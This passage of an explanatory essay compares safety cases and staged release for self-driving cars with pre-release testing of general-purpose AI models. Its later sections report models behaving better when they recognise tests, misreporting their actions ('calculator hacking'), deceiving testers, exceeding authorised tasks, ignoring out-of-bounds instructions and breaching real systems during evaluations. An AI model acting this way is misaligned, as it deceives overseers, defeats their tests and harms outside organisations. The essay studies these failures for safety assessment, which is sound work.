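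The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their methods in all three settings are credible and must use the results in a safety case.

After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Mondaq lists collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) among the reportable events. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour, because such learning could gradually make the car different from the one in the safety case.

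Regulation No. 185 can enter into force no earlier than about 30 January 2027 because of the United Nations objection period, although UN News expected this to happen in about a month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. The vote on the guidance document is due in March, so the first applicants may have to prepare without a final version.

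The guidance will not set a crash rate either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one drafting proposal would let manufacturers compare the car with a model of a good driver, assess its behaviour, or combine the two, with no approach "presumed better". GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack a matching assessment provision. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same car.

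### Tested competencies in the United States

NHTSA plans a different kind of rule. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and set tests to measure them. It will first ask for public comment and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a car meets the requirements. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective.

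A fixed test applies equally to every company. The result doesn't depend on how well a manufacturer writes its safety case or how much an assessor knows, and a regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. If the test for lane closures includes several layouts, a car that drives between the cones fails regardless of its safety case.

However, a manufacturer can tune its software to a published test. A short test also provides little evidence about rare failures, since a car that passes ten runs could still fail up to 26 per cent of the time (at 95 per cent confidence). A safety case can cover hazards the regulator never thought of, and manufacturers can adapt it to a new design without waiting years for a new rule. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American licensing authorities, supported the performance-based approach of the draft UN rules over a prescriptive one.

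Regulators could combine the two approaches by using tests to reject cars that lack basic skills, varying the test details so that manufacturers cannot prepare for the exact runs, and requiring a safety case for everything else. NHTSA may move in this direction. On 31 July 2026 it opened a separate consultation on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on both safety cases and behavioural competencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

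### Do safety cases mislead their readers?

In September 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. The contractor presented the work as complete with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open.

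Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, made this criticism more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also pointed out that little evidence showed that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

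Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having them produced by the people who operate the equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that aims to refute the claim, and they held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters (reasons for doubt). Such measures help only if the critics are independent and have enough time and information. An author who has to list defeaters may choose ones that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues count confirmation bias among the limitations of Assurance 2.0, even though the method is built around defeaters.

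There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases improve decisions. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in published safety arguments, which shows that mistakes reach publication, but also that outsiders can find them when the argument is explicit. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on release decisions. Researchers could plant serious flaws in the evidence for several systems, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without one, and count how many flaws each group finds. Until someone does this, support for safety cases rests mainly on professional judgement, and regulators have good reason to test some of the claims themselves.

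### Releasing in stages

Even a good safety case leaves the crash rate uncertain, so makers can limit the first release and expand it only if the cars perform well. They might limit it to 50 cars, a few routes, daylight driving or a maximum number of miles.

The makers should set the stopping rules before each stage, because it is easy to explain away a bad event after it happens. Serious crashes are too rare to be the only trigger. Suppose the makers would accept one wrongful entry into a closed lane per million miles, and agree to stop if there are three in the first million. A car with exactly the acceptable rate would trigger the rule by chance 8 per cent of the time, and a car with five times that rate would trigger it 88 per cent of the time.

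Near misses provide more data than crashes, but this data is useful only if near misses predict crashes. The European Commission tested possible indicators on American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result does not establish that a driverless fleet with fewer close approaches will also have fewer crashes.

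In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how far safe operation in one stage can justify moving to a larger one. Their "confidence bootstrapping" is related to conservative Bayesian inference, but it concerns the chance of an accident in the next stage rather than the long-run accident rate.

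A simple version shows how this works. Suppose the safety case justifies 90 per cent confidence that the car will practically never cause a serious crash. In the other 10 per cent of cases, it causes them at some unknown rate r. After T miles without such a crash, the chance of one in the next t miles is

0.1e^(−rT) (1 − e^(−rt)) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−rT))

Since nobody knows r, the assessor uses the value that makes this chance highest:

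| Length of the next stage, compared with the miles so far | Highest chance of a serious crash in it |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| The same | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

The limit is low for short stages because a very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, while a fairly safe one is unlikely to crash in the next few miles. If the makers accept a 2.6 per cent risk per stage, they can double the total distance each time. After the first million miles, six such stages bring the total to 64 million.

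If the initial confidence is 50 per cent instead of 90, the limit for a stage that doubles the distance rises from 2.6 to 17 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so a million miles on quiet roads at night do not justify a larger stage in the rush hour. It does not cover the first stage, when there are no earlier miles, so safety drivers, low speeds and the rest of the safety case have to limit the risk then.

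### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Staged release includes members of the public in the test. Passengers choose to take part by riding in the car, but pedestrians and other drivers do not, and the company receives most of the profit. Medical researchers generally need consent before they expose someone to an experimental treatment, but a city cannot get consent from everyone who crosses the road.

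Defenders of staged release answer that roads already expose people to risks they did not choose, such as learner drivers, and that delay can also cause deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled many possible futures. In most of them, releasing self-driving cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

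That answer works only if the cars are already safer, which the early stages are supposed to establish. If they are not, staging limits the harm. Suppose the freeway car has ten times the human rate of serious-injury crashes. It would have about one such crash in a first stage of a million miles, compared with 0.1 for human drivers. It would have about 100 in an immediate full release of 100 million miles, compared with 10 for human drivers.

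The objection therefore limits how companies may test on public roads, but does not rule out testing there. Before the first stage, a company should have good reason to expect that its cars will add no risk for the people around them, either overall or for pedestrians alone. It should publish its stopping rules and results, compensate anyone its cars injure, without a long dispute over fault, and avoid concentrating the early miles in neighbourhoods that will get little use from the service.

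## Testing general-purpose AI models before release

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, accepts almost any request a person can type. Many also use tools to search the web, run programs and edit files. When developers decide whether to release such a model, they have no narrow operational design domain (ODD), stable operational profile or complete specification for it.

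Usage rules are the closest thing a general-purpose AI model has to an operational design domain (ODD). They forbid uses such as making weapons, but users still send forbidden requests, and the model has to recognise them even when they are disguised. A self-driving car limited to daytime driving can use a clock to detect that night is near, but a model has no sensor that can detect a user's reason for asking about a toxin.

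The operational profile shifts as people find new uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The median variation in their rates while one model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Nobody can write a specification of which answers are acceptable for every request, and the proofs that supporters of guaranteed safe AI want would need a formal one.

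Developers limit the damage a bad answer can do. A model that has permission to read a mailbox but not to send from it cannot email anyone's secrets, whatever output it produces. Developers also widen access in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research in isolated environments, then use by employees, then release to the public, with a safety review between stages. Developers use samples of past conversations in place of an operational profile.

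### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from past use and the model answers all of them acceptably. By the 3/p rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The developer might tolerate that many clumsy answers, but not even one that gives working instructions for a chemical weapon.

Larger samples help only up to a point. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion a day, a failure rate of one in 100 million would still produce about ten failures daily, and the developer would need to run 300 million test prompts without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

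### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. It distinguishes a prompt that nearly worked from one that never would, even if both produced refusals in the test. The method uses these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

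1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000. For a specific harmful answer, the tester can calculate p from the model's own word probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, the tester fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions.
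4. The tester extends the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

A straight line means that the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third at each further step:

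| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten.

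The worst-prompt forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The method tended to err on the safe side. It underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

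A release can be unsafe even if the worst prompt is unlikely to elicit a harmful answer, because small risks accumulate over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. The researchers therefore forecast this combined risk as well.

The forecasts covered sets of prompts up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, which nobody can check before release. The method also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, but attackers change their wording when a prompt fails. The experiments used Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, which are now old, so a developer would have to check that the straight line still holds for a current model.

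### Replaying past conversations on a new model

Another weakness of ordinary tests is that their prompts seldom resemble real use. Williams and colleagues addressed this by taking a real conversation, cutting it off after one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release, which the developer can later check by grading real conversations in the same way.

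The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release. Their analysis of three earlier models was retrospective.

Replay predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of these misbehaviours. Replay was right about those 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual test. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

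A much cruder forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, but a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds those will be.

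The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

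Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated review of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is only one success, however, and the fault was fairly common. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such rare failures. Even with this sampling, replay would miss dangers that arise only from abilities or tools the old model lacked, since no past conversation would involve them.

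Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI warns on its alignment blog that old public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current private ones.

### Too few long tasks

Developers also set a model tasks to find out what it can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person would need for the task. In May 2026 METR said that its test suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably, and that estimates above 16 hours should not be trusted.

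For example, if a suite has ten tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If it completes all ten, the suite can't show whether the model's limit is two days or two months. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to establish how long they take a person, and a single attempt at a 160-hour task is a month's work.

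This gap weakens any safety argument that relies on a model's limitations. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a long cyberattack by itself. Failures on a suite of shorter tasks could once have supported that claim, but the suite provides no such evidence when a model completes nearly all of the tasks.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported the results of training models not to take covert actions. The training made the models recognise tests more often, and they took fewer covert actions when they recognised one. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

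In newer measurements on GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of the model classify records as tests or real conversations. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of reasoning about a possible test or about how its overseers would judge it.

| | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
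| The model reasons that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about its overseers | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use when asked, but does not show that it does so unprompted. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. In its summary of the study, OpenAI adds that many of its traditional tests use real prompts and avoid the problem. These figures cannot be added to the trend from 2025 because the models and measures differ.

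Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a conversation as a test, and otherwise misbehaves in 1 reply in 100. If it classifies 99 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 1 reply in 10,000 during testing and about 1 in 105 in real use.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its results can also look worse than they should. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises without the company's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected the behaviour. A model might attack more readily if it believes the targets are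 fake. But in some runs Astra ignored explicit instructions about what was out of bounds, which is a failure whether or not it believed the targets were real.

### Tests that reached real systems

Several times in 2026, models being tested or trained acted on real systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

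On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that should have been offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

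These incidents undermine the assumption, common in testing before release, that a failure in a test harms nobody. "The test environment is isolated" is itself a safety claim, and it needs evidence that applies to the model under test, since an environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. A failure can also harm organisations that never agreed to take part. The test score will not reflect such harm unless someone also monitors what happens outside the environment.

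OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This restriction makes the tests safer but less realistic, because people will use the released model with the web and other live services. Williams and colleagues tried to make the tests more realistic by having a language model simulate tool responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and asked another model to tell real continuations from simulated ones.

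With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The judge was a language model, and a stronger model might still notice differences. Read-only access also gives the simulation some contact with live systems, so its safety depends on the restriction holding.

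### Safety cases for training

A safety case that begins at release comes too late if the model can cause harm during training. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases about reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover alignment (whether the model acts as intended), containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, set thresholds that would block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions.

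The proposal covers the stage in which the September incident occurred, and a blocking threshold sets in advance what decision follows from a measurement. But the guidelines do not cover use by employees or the public. OpenAI also describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Following a list of good practices shows that a developer took care, but it does not show that the residual risk is acceptable.

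Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent". OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

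- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could refute each of these claims, but they depend on each other. A clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if the model can hide its reasoning, as are clean test results if it recognises tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

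### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

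The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. Testing only for persistence or only for unauthorised actions could have been misleading, because training a model to keep going may also make it less likely to stop and ask.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor avoids some of the difficulties of estimating a failure rate. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one does so in 40 of the same tasks. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so the developer has good reason to think the new model is worse, even if the tasks are too unusual to show how often either model would exceed its authority in use. However, if the first model in a series was unsafe, later ones can be unsafe too, even if each is no worse than the last.

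When models may recognise tests, bad results are also more trustworthy than good ones. If recognising a test usually improves a model's behaviour, a model that deceives its testers will probably deceive users too, but one that passes may behave worse in use. The Astra decision therefore rested on the more trustworthy kind of result. It shows that tests can stop a release when faults are common enough to appear in them, but not that models that pass are free of rare faults.

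The decision had a commercial cost, and thezvi praised OpenAI in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* for announcing it openly. But outsiders cannot check "the bar". Without the failure rates and a pass mark fixed beforehand, they cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a competitor were ahead.

OpenAI's written rules leave the release decision with the company. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, forbids releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The rule is similar to the acceptance criterion in a car's safety case, but it sets no figure for the residual risk.

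Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards for the industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the level that triggers a review. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
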